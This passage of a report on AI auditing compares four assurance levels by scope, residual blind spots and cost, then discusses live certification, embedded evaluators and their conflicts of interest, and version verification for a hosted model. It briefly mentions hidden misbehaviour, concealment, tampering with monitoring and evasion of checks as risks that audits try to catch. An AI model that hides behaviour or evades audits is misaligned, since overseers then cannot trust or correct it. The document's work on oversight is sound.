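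| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What could still escape them | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on or off | Intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some internal workings, samples of logs, and staff in interviews | Sophisticated fraud, or faults in areas they didn't sample | $1 million or more |
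| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and safety decisions | Tampering with hardware or with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything at AAL-3, plus surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

Larch's certificate resembles AAL-1 in its narrow scope, although the evaluator had the weights. Brundage and colleagues warn that conclusions at AAL-1 "have a short half-life". At AAL-2, auditors also use statistical signatures of a model's behaviour to check that the company has deployed the model they examined. AAL-3 adds cryptographic records of training and deployment, and AAL-4 adds hardware attestation.

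Under a system of live certification, each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way the company offers the service. If one of these changes materially, the auditor flags or downgrades the certificate until someone has reviewed it. The timing of reviews depends on their subject. A company's safety culture might need a review once or twice a year, while a new release or serious incident would prompt an immediate review, and software would monitor the live service continuously.

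Brundage and colleagues point to aviation and information security, where organisations must already keep meeting the conditions of their certificates. They concede that AI systems change more often than most certified products, and that there is no agreed threshold for a material change. Live certification therefore needs triggers like those of Abraham and Bucknall, and setting them is difficult in the same way.

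Most of the scheme was still a plan when they published it in January 2026. Auditors had already piloted AAL-1, and they thought AAL-2 would be possible by the middle of the year with enough investment. They described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time, but thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy spending began soon. Some contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits. The analysis may still be right, but its cost and readiness estimates need testing in practice.

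In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Such evaluators could test the exact snapshot the company planned to release before customers received it. They might also get the deep access that METR says evaluators need to detect hidden misbehaviour.

However, a company that makes a voluntary pledge can withdraw it, and evaluators who depend on the company for access may hesitate to publish bad news. Brundage and colleagues recommend safeguards against similar pressures on auditors. These include waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit, public disclosure of financial ties and, from AAL-3, payment by someone other than the company.

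Embedded evaluators would also do little for the pharmacy, because one company develops Larch and another hosts it. An evaluator at the developer's office could examine every new version without knowing which one the host had loaded or what system prompt the host used. To help the pharmacy, the evaluator would have to publish a signed result for each version, along with that version's digest, and the host would still have to prove which version was answering.
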